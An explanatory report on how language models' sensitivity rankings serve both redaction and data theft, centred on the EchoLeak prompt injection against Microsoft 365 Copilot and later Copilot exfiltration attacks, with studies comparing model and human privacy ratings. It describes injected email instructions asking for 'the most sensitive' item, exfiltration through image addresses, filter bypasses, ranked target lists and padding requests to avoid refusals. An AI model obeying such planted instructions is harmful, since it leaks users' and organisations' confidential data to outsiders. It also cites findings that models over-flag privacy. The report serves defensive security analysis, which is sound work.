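# Language models' judgments of sensitivity and their use in attack and defence

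## What it means for a language model to judge sensitivity

A large language model generates text in response to its context, which consists of the application designer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or emails the application has retrieved, and any notes from earlier sessions. A sensitivity judgment is the model's answer when asked which parts of that context are most confidential. The answer may be a score for each item or a ranking of them all. A defender can use it to decide what to mask or block, and an attacker can use it to decide what to steal without knowing beforehand what the context contains.

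Suppose an office assistant has four items in its context: Friday's lunch menu, a list of what twelve employees earn, a plan to buy a competitor, and the password to the payroll system. A model ranking them by confidentiality might put the password first, then the acquisition plan, then the salaries, and the menu last. The order of the first two is debatable, but there is little doubt that the menu belongs last. A redaction tool, which removes or masks sensitive passages before someone shares a text, starts at the top of this list and leaves the menu alone. Data loss prevention (DLP), which the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines as procedures and mechanisms that stop sensitive data from leaving a security boundary, applies the list later, when data is about to leave. A thief who can query the same model asks for the top items. All three use the same ranking, so a model that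 gets better at helping the redaction tool also gets better at helping the thief, unless something else tells their requests apart, such as a check on who is asking.

### How a ranking becomes a step in an attack

The person who steals information through a language model is usually someone other than its user. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this the indirect form of the attack, as opposed to the direct form, in which the user is the attacker. It explains that generative models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so anyone who controls some of the data can try to issue commands.

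The attacker then needs an exfiltration channel, a way to get the stolen text out of the system. NIST's examples include an assistant that forwards emails to the attacker's inbox and one that requests a web address on the attacker's server with the private data written into it. The programmer Simon Willison's widely used summary, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), is that the risk arises when one system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

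Theft does not require a judgment of sensitivity, which is not among those three conditions. NIST reports that for certain models, a small set of fixed queries, including one that asks the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation, was enough to extract more than 60% of the hidden prompts in some tests. It also reports that the same techniques work on retrieved documents. An attacker who can copy everything does not need to pick out the sensitive material inside the victim's system and can sort through it afterwards.

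Choosing which data to send matters when the channel can carry only a little. The limit may be technical, since a web address holds only so many characters, or the attacker may impose it. MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques includes sending data in small, fixed-size pieces to stay below the thresholds that trigger network alerts.

An attacker who can take out only a little data, and has no language model to help choose it, has to know what to look for. Searching a mailbox takes a search term, and a pattern that finds card numbers will not find an acquisition plan code-named after a river. NIST notes something similar about a related attack, the extraction of memorised training data, which yields more when the attacker already knows more. An untargeted request asks for the most sensitive item without naming it, leaving the model to identify it. EchoLeak, an email attack on an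 office assistant, used such a request. Because the request names nothing specific, an attacker can send it unchanged to a law firm and a hospital.

In security research, an attack primitive is a basic capability that an attacker can reuse as one step in many different attacks. *PrimSynth* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on the Linux kernel, quotes the definition that Google's Project Zero team gave in 2020: "A capability granted during an exploit that is reasonably generic." One class of primitive in the study is the arbitrary write, which lets an attacker alter memory at a location they choose. An arbitrary write doesn't steal anything by itself, but attackers chain it with other primitives to take control of the machine.

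A sensitivity ranking is generic in this sense, and an attacker can easily chain it with a prompt injection before it and an exfiltration channel after it. Unlike the ranking, a kernel primitive is already a breach. *PrimSynth* describes it as a program state that violates security requirements and gives the attacker more than the original program offered. A model that ranks its context by confidentiality is using an ability its developers want it to have. The breach lies in who asked for the ranking and where the answer goes, so the ranking itself has no bug to patch.

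### What the choice is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a context holds 50 items, one worth 100 to a thief and the other 49 worth 1 each, and that the thief can extract only one. A thief who picks at random gets on average (100 + 49) / 50 = 2.98. A thief with a model that finds the valuable item 80% of the time and otherwise returns an ordinary one gets on average 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1 = 80.2, about 27 times as much.

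The advantage of ranking shrinks as the channel widens. A haul of *k* items is worth *k*, plus 99 if it includes the valuable item, so its expected worth is *k* + 99*p*, where *p* is the chance that the valuable item is included. For a random haul, *p* is *k*/50. For a ranked haul, *p* depends on where the ranking puts the valuable item when it doesn't put it first. If each of the 49 lower places is equally likely, *p* is 0.8 + 0.2(*k* − 1)/49.

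| Items the channel carries | Random haul | Ranked haul | Gain from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.98 | 80.2 | 77.2 |
| 10 | 29.8 | 92.8 | 63.0 |
| 25 | 74.5 | 113.9 | 39.4 |
| 50 | 149 | 149 | 0 |

If the channel has room for ten items, the ranking still triples the total value of the items taken. The ranking adds nothing if the channel has room for all 50 items or if every item is worth the same.

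Comparing the model with a random pick makes its contribution look larger, because most thieves could do better than pick at random. If a plain search for words like "password" and "confidential" finds the valuable item half the time, its average haul is 50.5, and the model's contribution drops from 77.2 to 29.7. Judging the model's contribution to a real incident therefore requires estimating what the attacker could have found without the model's judgment, which will often be quite a lot.

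At 80% accuracy, a tool that masks only the top-ranked item leaves the valuable one exposed one time in five. Over ten such contexts, if errors are independent, the chance that the tool protects every valuable item is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A thief who robs all ten contexts when they are unprotected will almost certainly get at least one valuable item. Real errors are probably not independent, since a model that overlooks one odd kind of secret will tend to overlook similar ones. Unlike the thief, the defender can compensate by masking far more than one item, but this makes the document less useful.

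### Four senses of "represent"

People mean at least four different things when they ask whether models *should* represent sensitivity. These meanings apply to the payroll password case as follows.

1. Internal encoding. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. The model encodes sensitivity if those numbers differ systematically between, say, a proper disclosure of the password and an improper one. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, look for this by fitting a simple classifier to the activations at the end of a prompt. The model does not have to write a word.
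2. A stated rating. Someone asks how confidential the password is, and the model answers "very", or "9 out of 10", or puts it at the head of a list.
3. A secrecy instruction. The context contains a sentence telling the model not to reveal the password. Here a person has already done the judging and has written the verdict into the same text that the model reads.
4. An external label. Ordinary software keeps a confidentiality mark on the file and decides who may open it. The model may never see the mark. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for document retrieval, puts its privacy enforcement outside the model in this way, on the ground that models so often fail to honour constraints they have been asked to honour.

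Each of these can occur without the others. Wang, Xiong and Shu report that some models leak information even though their activations distinguish acceptable from unacceptable sharing. A model may correctly rate a password's sensitivity when asked, even though the file containing it has no protective label, and a clerk may stamp "confidential" on a document that contains nothing sensitive.

The evidence divides in the same way. Classifiers fitted to activations provide evidence about internal encoding. Researchers test stated ratings when they compare a model's scores with people's, and attackers rely on these ratings when they ask a model to choose. Experiments in which a prompt names a secret and forbids its disclosure test secrecy instructions, and tests of access control provide evidence about external labels. A theft that used a stated rating does not show that models should have no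 internal encoding of sensitivity, since a defence might be able to use that encoding to stop the leak. A reliable external label is not evidence that the model behind it has good judgment, because such labels are meant to work without depending on that judgment.

### Contextual integrity

For personal information, a well-developed theory rejects the view, used in this report so far, that sensitivity is a property of the item itself. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that privacy requires information to be gathered and shared in ways that suit the context and follow its norms of distribution. She took the underlying idea, that social life divides into spheres with their own rules, from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defined privacy as the appropriate flow of information, rather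 than as secrecy or blocking that flow, and made no presumption against information moving.

Five parameters describe a flow. For the salary list, the data subject is the employee the figures are about, the sender is the personnel office, the recipient is the firm that runs the payroll, and the information type is pay. The fifth parameter, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality, the subject's consent or a legal requirement. Changing even one parameter makes a different flow, and *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) concludes that one must then ask again whether the flow is justified. For example, it would be wrong to send the same figures to a curious colleague instead of the payroll firm.

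*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) tests this contrast with a customer's home address. In one scenario another shopper asks for it during a chat about laptops, and in another the delivery team asks for it after checkout. The model should withhold the address from the shopper but share it with the delivery team. A score based on the address alone, combined with a fixed threshold for sharing, would produce the same decision in both cases, so it cannot get both right.

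People's judgments vary in the same way. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, showed 569 respondents short scenarios that systematically varied who received the data and what they did with it. Both strongly affected how well the handling of sensitive information met respondents' expectations. This makes it harder to check a model's ratings against human ones, because if a survey asks how sensitive a medical record is without specifying the recipient, respondents may imagine different recipients.

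The theory leaves some room for simple rankings. Nissenbaum accepts that it can make sense to sort information into just two categories when the setting fixes most of the parameters. A hospital's access system, for instance, might put mental disorders under tighter conditions than most other diagnoses. But she urges vigilance about the assumptions behind such shortcuts. A request for "the most sensitive item" also rests on an unstated assumption, that the recipient is an outsider with no right to any of the information. Under that assumption, it is reasonable to rank the items by the harm their disclosure would cause.

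That is exactly the thief's situation, and roughly that of DLP software watching a company's boundary. It doesn't describe an assistant that answers colleagues, clients and suppliers all day very well. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, includes scenarios in which the same content is right to send to one recipient and wrong to send to another, and a single ranking of sensitivity doesn't help with those. So a one-dimensional judgment of sensitivity is probably more useful to an attacker than it is for most of the everyday decisions a model makes about sharing.

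Ranking items one by one can also miss what the items reveal together. Nissenbaum illustrates this with a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions at a party that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Later, a guest says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. The two remarks together identify the guest as a murderer, but a redaction tool that scored them separately might well let both through because neither would rank high on a list of secrets.

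Contextual integrity is a theory of personal information, but only one of the three confidential items in the office assistant's context, the salary list, is about particular people. The acquisition plan and the password are matters of organisational confidentiality, which depends mainly on whether the organisation has authorised the disclosure. NIST similarly defines data confidentiality as the protection of sensitive information from unauthorised access and disclosure. Companies need to protect both personal and organisational information. Liu and Kuhn (2010), in *Data Loss Prevention*, wrote of leaks of "sensitive personal and corporate data" and listed lost competitiveness, damaged reputation and lawsuits among the harms.

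The salary list is both personal and corporate information, and something can be sensitive in one sense but not the other. An employee who tells a friend what she earns violates nobody's privacy, even if her employer objects. A model that has learned ordinary social norms from its training text may be a fair judge of personal matters like this one. The sensitivity of corporate secrets depends more on particular facts. An acquisition plan is among the most valuable documents a company holds until it announces the deal, after which much of the plan is public knowledge. A model can rank the plan correctly only if its context or existing knowledge shows whether the deal has been announced.

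## EchoLeak: an email that asked for the most sensitive item

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the widely used AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could have stolen confidential text from an employee's Copilot session by sending the employee one email, and the employee would not have had to click on anything. The email contained an untargeted request for the most sensitive item in Copilot's context, which worked in the discoverers' demonstration.

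### How the email got in and the data got out

Aim Labs, the research team of the security start-up Aim Security, discovered the flaw and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal web pages and chat history. It then puts whatever looks relevant into the context of a language model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4. Only people inside the organisation can open Copilot, but anyone can send them an email, and Copilot may retrieve that email along with the organisation's own data.

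An attacker can't know what the employee will ask, so Aim Labs wrote a long email that covered many office subjects, from onboarding to leave of absence, and repeated its instructions under each. In the team's demonstration, questions on various topics brought the email into the model's context, though Ravia gives no success rate.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the public record, notes that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the data had to leave by another route. Copilot's answers could include images, and a browser requests an image from its web address as soon as the answer appears. If the address contained stolen text, the browser sent that text out without the user clicking anything. The attack also got past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter, its removal of outside links and its limits on where images could come from.

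Aim Security's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. The team reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to that same month. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Gruss thought five months was very slow for such a fix and attributed the delay partly to the problem's novelty.

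Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high, according to the copy of the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Both rated the threat to confidentiality as high. Microsoft also judged that the damage reached beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter data to a limited extent, while the National Vulnerability Database judged that neither was true.

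There are no known victims. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customers, Ravia knew of no affected customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the vulnerability record. Microsoft's statement did not explain how it had checked, but Microsoft runs the service and was better placed to check than anyone else.

### What the email left to the model

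In the central instruction, the attacker told Copilot to take "THE MOST sensitive secret / personal information" from the document, the context or the earlier messages, and to use it in building a web address for a server the attacker had specified.

The attacker could hardly have been more specific, because most of what is in Copilot's context depends on what the employee has been asking about. According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in that context: the chat history, whatever Copilot had just fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. If an employee asks about parental leave, Copilot may fetch the leave policy and her email to the personnel office about a pregnancy she has not yet announced. If she asks about a supplier, it may fetch the prices her company has negotiated. A request for the payroll password would get nothing in either case,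 but a request for the most sensitive item could get the pregnancy from the first context and the prices from the second, even though the attacker had thought of neither.

The instruction that Ravia published has Copilot choose from material already in its context, although Goldman describes Copilot digging into internal files on the attacker's behalf. The instruction could not expose a password in a file that Copilot had not retrieved, and if the context held little sensitive material, the most sensitive item might have been next week's meeting agenda.

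Choosing the most sensitive item mattered more because the stolen data had to fit in a web address. Suppose the context is 100,000 characters long and the address has room for 2,000. An instruction to repeat everything works when the attacker can read the model's whole answer, but here it would deliver only the first 2% of the context. If a twelve-character password is equally likely to be anywhere in the context, the attacker would have about a one-in-fifty chance of getting it. A model that recognises the password can easily fit it into the address.

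The practical limit on length may be tighter than the formal one, because the model has to write out the stolen text correctly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports attacks on a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 without defences against prompt injection, using 500 test examples for each kind of theft. Password reset tokens, which averaged 65 characters, were harder for every attack to steal than passport or social security numbers of ten characters or fewer, and the paper attributes this to the difference in length. Newer models probably copy long strings more reliably.

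EchoLeak shows that an untargeted request could produce something to steal, but Ravia doesn't report how often Copilot picked the most valuable item. His account includes no tests on contexts where that item was known.

### Scope violation or ordinary prompt injection

Ravia calls the instruction the "core red flag" of the attack because an email from outside the organisation referred to material beyond the email itself. His objection has little to do with the words "the most sensitive". He proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In his view, this breaks the principle of least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs.

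He compares the email to an underprivileged program that uses a privileged one to reach what it cannot reach itself. Unix systems let ordinary users start certain programs that run with an administrator's rights. For instance, a user changing a password cannot write to the password file, but the program that makes the change can. EchoLeak's email likewise had no access to the company's files and used Copilot's access instead.

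The comparison is weaker for defence. A password program does one job, and its programmer can write rules for which requests to accept. Copilot takes requests in ordinary language for almost any kind of office work, and Ravia himself says that such unstructured input is extremely hard to validate.

Willison, in a reply with the same title as Ravia's account, saw no new pattern in EchoLeak and little need for a term. He called it an extended variant of thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. He attributed it to a familiar weakness, that models read instructions and data together regardless of their source. He compared this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database treats text typed into a web form as a command. Gruss gave Goldman nearly the same explanation, saying that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

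Both sides class EchoLeak as an indirect prompt injection, but Ravia also wants a narrower term. He compares this to buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than that area can hold. Stack overflows are one type of buffer overflow, and he argues that having a name for them was important in developing a defence specific to them, the "stack canary", a value placed in memory whose corruption reveals the attack.

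The new term is partly justified in the same way, because it points to a defence that "prompt injection" does not. An email that makes Copilot answer in verse is a prompt injection, but it takes nobody's data. A defence against scope violations could ignore that email and concentrate on stopping outside text from controlling the use of internal data, perhaps with labels that software enforces outside the model. Reddy and Gujral propose something similar. If Copilot never used emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, EchoLeak would fail. They did not test this rule, and it has a drawback, because employees do ask about emails from strangers.

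Willison's three conditions for this kind of theft (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) lead to much the same remedy without the new term "scope violation". He seems right that the pattern was old, though the term is still a handy name for the boundary that the attack crossed. Neither description depends on whether the attacker or the model chose the item to steal. An email that asked for the payroll password by name would also have been a prompt injection and a scope violation, but a filter that looked for phrases like "most sensitive" would have missed it.

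### The same attack with a named target

EchoLeak would almost certainly have worked if the email had named a specific item instead of asking for the most sensitive one, provided that item was in the context. Copilot would have retrieved the email in the same way, and the browser would have requested the image whatever text its address contained.

The attack would have succeeded less often if the email had asked for a specific kind of item, such as a password. Suppose the email goes to 1,000 employees and each of them asks Copilot one question that retrieves it. Suppose 300 of the resulting contexts contain something worth stealing, and 20 of those contain a password. An email that asks for a password succeeds at most 20 times. One that asks for the most sensitive item succeeds 240 times if the model picks correctly 80% of the time. The attacker also receives several hundred worthless results,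 but discarding them takes almost no effort.

These numbers are invented, and an attacker has better alternatives than naming a single target. The email could rank several targets, asking for a password, then bank details if there is no password, then a salary if there are no bank details either. If the list covers 200 of the 300 valuable contexts and the model never misses a listed item, the attack succeeds 200 times, compared with 240 when the model chooses. A list that covers more than 80% of the valuable contexts would work better than leaving the choice to the model.

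So the advantage of an untargeted request depends mostly on how much of an organisation's valuable information an outsider would not think to ask for. Any outsider would think of passwords and card numbers, but they are less likely to think of an unannounced pregnancy or a supplier's prices, which a model reading them in context might still recognise as valuable. The instruction in EchoLeak gave Copilot some guidance by asking for a secret or personal information, but these categories are so broad that Copilot still had to do nearly all the choosing.

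### Later attacks on Copilot

Researchers have since published at least four more ways to steal data through Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and Microsoft has patched all of these attacks. None of the prompts they published included a request for the most sensitive item.

*Reprompt* (2026), by the security company Varonis, described an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that began when the victim clicked a link. The prompts first asked for the user's name, local time and location, then for everything Copilot had learned about the user, and finally for a summary of the last conversation. The request for everything did not name a particular fact or ask Copilot to choose one. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

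Reprompt had less need for the model to rank data by sensitivity because it could extract more data. After each answer, the attacker's server could send Copilot another request, so Varonis saw no limit on how much the attack could take. The server could also base each request on the last answer, for example by probing for more sensitive details after learning the victim's industry. The attacker could therefore explore and do much of the choosing that EchoLeak left to the model, since the EchoLeak attacker had to write the whole request before seeing any data.

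Varonis's *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a later attack on the business product that EchoLeak had targeted. The prompt told Copilot to find an email the user had received and put its title into a web address. A title is short enough to fit and can be valuable. The one in Varonis's example contained a security code. The prompt specified the kind of item and the part to take, but did not ask Copilot to judge which email mattered most.

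Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) includes sample prompts for using Copilot to search a connected mailbox for passwords, credentials and reset links, and to search stored files for names such as "internal" or "HR". Other prompts were requests for two weeks of calendar entries or the last ten chat messages. In one test, Copilot returned an email with a password in plain text. This is essentially a keyword search, and it worked well for secrets that appear alongside a predictable word such as "password".

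*Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red about a conference talk, describes two more attacks. In one demonstration, the attack told Copilot to look for an email about "the code", and the test mailbox held an email with that subject line. In the other, a document planted an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory to leak any passwords and codes the user later mentioned. The attacker could not name a password the user had not yet typed, so Copilot had to recognise one when it appeared. This required some judgment of what counts as secret, but Copilot did not have to rank secrets against one another.

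These disclosures make it hard to argue that data theft through an assistant needs an untargeted request, but they are weaker evidence about what a real thief would prefer. The researchers generally worked with accounts whose contents they knew or had arranged, so they could easily ask for a specific item such as "the code". Most of the attacks could also make Copilot search for new material, whereas EchoLeak's published instruction could only draw on what the victim's question had already retrieved. Keywords are useful to an attacker who can search, but an attacker who gets a single look at an unknown context has more use for the model's judgment of what is sensitive.

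### What experiments show about naming the target

No published controlled experiment appears to have settled the matter by giving a model the same contexts and the same way to send data out, once with a named target and once with a request for the most sensitive item. Such a test would not be difficult to run. It would need contexts where there is agreement on which item is most valuable, and a third condition with a ranked list like the one above.

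One experiment suggests that naming a target can backfire even when the model has access to it. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested injections against models acting as banking assistants. An injection that asked only for the password failed every time on every model but one, a version of Llama 4. The success rate rose significantly when the injection also asked for one or two other items, such as the account balance or home address. The paper also gives examples of models refusing to disclose highly sensitive information.

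A model can plausibly treat a request for a password as a warning sign and become less wary when the password is one item among several. If so, a request for "the most sensitive" item might be refused too, since its purpose is even more obvious. Such wariness did not protect Copilot in early 2025, when it complied in Aim Labs' demonstration. But the banking experiment did not include an untargeted request, and models differ in what they refuse.

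*Power of Words* (2025) compared targeted and untargeted requests by chatbots that coax private information out of people. Untargeted attempts obtained some private information in 85.9% of cases, with an average of 2.26 disclosures per dialogue when the chatbot used manipulative strategies. They produced more disclosures than targeted attempts and worked whatever the conversation was about, while the success of targeted attempts depended on the setting. But the disclosures were heavily concentrated in a few categories. Targeted attempts obtained authenticating information 43.7% of the time, and untargeted ones never did.

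These figures don't apply directly to a model's context, because they come from people deciding what to reveal, and people have good reason to be more careful with a password than with their age or job. "Untargeted" also meant accepting whatever information came up, whereas EchoLeak's email asked for the most sensitive item. Still, the overall success rate was high even though the attacks never obtained one of the most valuable kinds of information, so an experiment on untargeted requests to models would have to score what the attacker obtained as well as how often the attacker obtained something.

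## How well model ratings of privacy match human ratings

EchoLeak's email left Copilot to decide what was most sensitive, and nobody scored its choices. Researchers have scored an easier task, in which models and people rate how private the same texts are. On personal writing, the better models come close to the average person's rating, but they are much worse at predicting a particular person's rating. Results on business and government documents are mixed.

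### 250 texts, 13 models and 677 people

Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, compared model and human ratings of 250 English texts, 25 from each of ten public collections. The collections were blog posts, emails from the energy company Enron, medical questions, mental health forum posts, tweets, Trustpilot reviews, Yelp reviews, and three sets of Reddit posts (confessions, requests for legal advice, and mental health). For seven of the collections, they trained a small model to guess each text's author or the author's gender, and chose texts for which this ranged from hard to easy. They chose texts from the other three at random.

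Models and people used the same five levels:

1. Harmless: no private or sensitive information and nothing that helps identify anyone.
2. Mostly not private: perhaps some indirect identifiers, such as a job or a town.
3. Somewhat private: some direct or indirect identifiers, and somewhat personal.
4. Very private: several identifiers, and clearly personal.
5. Extremely private: highly sensitive information, such as direct identifiers, that clearly should not be public.

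Seven of the 13 models were closed, available only through OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The other six, from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, were open for anyone to download. A simple prompt asked for any number from 1 to 5 without an explanation. An improved prompt added the definitions above and asked for a reason before the rating. Each model rated every text five times with each prompt, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. The improved prompt raised agreement among the 13 models only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.58 on the measure explained below. The comparisons with people use ratings from the improved prompt.

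The 677 participants came from 45 countries and rated 20 texts each, so each text received about 55 human ratings.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Two raters who call nearly everything harmless will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement in this study, corrects for that:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement among raters, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to the texts at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha can also be calculated with missing ratings, which was necessary here because no participant saw all 250 texts.

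Suppose a person rates four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 1, 3, 2 and 4. One version of alpha counts each disagreement as the squared difference between the two ratings. The squared differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their average, Dₒ, is 0.5. Pooling all eight ratings gives 28 pairs, whose average squared difference, Dₑ, is 2.86, so alpha is about 0.83.

If another model rates the texts 2, 3, 4 and 5, always one level above the person, Dₒ rises to 1, Dₑ is 3.43, and alpha falls to 0.71. This model puts the texts in the same order as the person, yet it gets a lower alpha than the model that swapped two of them. Alpha can therefore understate how useful a model would be to a thief, who needs only the order. A redaction tool that masks everything rated 4 or above depends on the levels themselves, and it will mask too much if the model rates too high.

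### Agreement among people and among models

People agreed only weakly, with an overall alpha of 0.39. Meisenbacher and colleagues also calculated alpha for each pair of people, which averaged 0.54. That figure deserves less weight because each person rated only 20 of the 250 texts, so two people had fewer than two texts in common on average.

Agreement was higher among North Americans (0.49) than among Africans (0.31), and lowest among people with doctorates (0.22). But every continent's average rating was between 2.2 and 2.4, so most of the disagreement was between individuals. The survey didn't say who would receive the texts, which may explain some of that disagreement.

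Agreement was 0.84 among the closed models but only 0.37 among the open ones. Much of this gap probably reflects model size. The two largest open models, with 70 billion and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), had an agreement of 0.83. Agreement was 0.55 between the two middle-sized models and 0.13, barely better than chance, between the two smallest. The smallest Llama rated tweets 3.2 on average, whereas GPT-4.1 rated them 1.0.

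Models can agree closely and still be wrong. OpenAI's three models had an agreement of 0.98 with one another, but models from one company probably share much of their training, so they could also share mistakes.

### The average person and the individual

The stronger models agreed closely with the average human rating of each text and much less with individual people's ratings. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Mistral Large 3, a newer open model, on the same 250 texts. The model's agreement with the average rating was 0.716, while its agreement with individual participants averaged 0.502.

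Arithmetic explains much of the difference between how well a model matches the average rating and how well it matches individual raters. Suppose five people rate a text 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, which averages 2.4, and a model rates it 2. The model is 0.4 away from the average, a squared difference of 0.16. Its squared differences from the five people average 2.4, because no single rating can be close to both 1 and 5. Even a model rating equal to the human average would have a mean squared difference of 2.24 from the five people.

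For the same reason, these results don't show that models judge privacy better than people do. A person's ratings would also usually match the average of everyone else's better than they match one other person's. Neither study reports how closely individual participants matched the average of the others. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that models may be the more objective evaluators, but their evidence is mainly that models are more consistent.

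Telling a model about a particular person helps it only a little in predicting that person's answers about privacy. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySIM*, gave nine models descriptions of 1,000 people from earlier studies, covering their experience with AI, their stated attitudes to privacy and, where available, their demographics. The models predicted each person's answers to questions about sharing data with AI systems. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 40.4% right. Larger models and more reasoning brought negligible gains.

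Models can predict a person's privacy decisions more accurately when given that person's past decisions. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 169 people whether they would accept nine ways of sharing the same sensitive information, in up to ten scenarios each. Given a person's decisions in six scenarios, GPT-5.4 correctly predicted 72.45% of that person's decisions in a new scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 71.98%. Guessing would get about half right, since people accepted almost exactly half of the disclosures. Providing the six examples improved accuracy by up to 11.41 percentage points, depending on the model.

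An assistant that decides what to share on someone's behalf needs to know that person's limits, and would still get more than a quarter of these decisions wrong. The average person's view of what is private is usually enough for a thief who has never met the victim.

### Why models rate texts as more private

Across all 250 texts, the models' ratings averaged 2.6 and people's averaged 2.4. People chose levels 1 and 2 more often than the models did, while the models more often chose 3 and 4. Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models tend to overestimate how private a text is. But averaging their published scores separately for closed and open models shows that the open ones account for the overall difference:

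| Texts | People | Seven closed models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health forum | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Reddit confessions | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Enron emails | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Tweets | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| All ten collections | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The closed models rated tweets and reviews as less private than people did, and posts on the mental health forum as more private. Two of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, accounted for most of the difference on the forum posts. This exaggerated contrast might help a thief, since it makes the sensitive texts stand out more.

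The reasons people and models gave suggest why they differ on sensitive topics. Among the 479 participants who explained how they had decided, some looked for names, places and employers, while others went by the topic or by how embarrassed the writer would be. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". By that rule, an anonymous account of suicidal thoughts would be rated harmless (1). The models nearly always considered both how sensitive the content was and how identifiable the person was, so an anonymous post could still get a high rating for its topic. The writer of one post wished for a magic switch to turn off anxiety and gave no name. The models rated this post 2.8 on average and people rated it 2.3.

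This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by adding or removing names. The scale also blurs the distinction, since its example of "highly sensitive information" is a direct identifier. Guo and colleagues varied detail and identifiability separately, writing each disclosure at three levels of each. People accepted 73.76% of the disclosures that were general and anonymous, but only 29.21% of those that were very detailed and fully identifiable. Acceptance fell as either increased, so a rating that ignored one would leave out part of what people care about.

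Other experiments have found models more cautious than people. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) describes a choice between a $12.50 battery from a shop that sells customers' data and a $15 one from a shop that does not. Every model always chose the $15 battery, compared with 70% of people.

Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025), in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, asked 25 models to find secrets planted among the hidden comments in scientific papers' source files. With personal data, the usual mistake was again to flag too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 42 of the 44 planted items and raised 24 false alarms. Passwords and other credentials were easier. GPT-5 found all 50 with three false alarms, and Claude Sonnet 4 found all 50 with none.

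### A classifier small enough for a laptop

Loiseau and colleagues wanted a judge that could run without sending private text to an outside company. They had Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, rate about 200,000 texts on the five-level scale. These texts came from the same ten collections as the 250 that people had rated, but did not include those 250. They then trained much smaller models to reproduce the ratings, a method called distillation. The best of these, Ettin-150M, has about 150 million parameters, roughly 4,500 times fewer than Mistral Large 3.

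On texts held back from training, Ettin-150M gave the same rating as its teacher 74.9% of the time. The table gives its F1 score for each level, out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of texts assigned to a level that belong there) with recall (the share of a level's texts that the classifier assigns to it).

| Level | Share of the labelled texts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmless | 46.0% | 91.5 |
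| 2. Mostly not private | 16.6% | 58.3 |
| 3. Somewhat private | 16.8% | 58.5 |
| 4. Very private | 14.2% | 63.6 |
| 5. Extremely private | 6.4% | 68.6 |

Across all its ratings, the classifier differed from the teacher by an average of 0.28 levels. About a quarter of its ratings were wrong, so the average wrong one was off by about 0.28 / 0.25 = 1.1 levels. At least 85% of the mistakes must therefore have been off by just one level.

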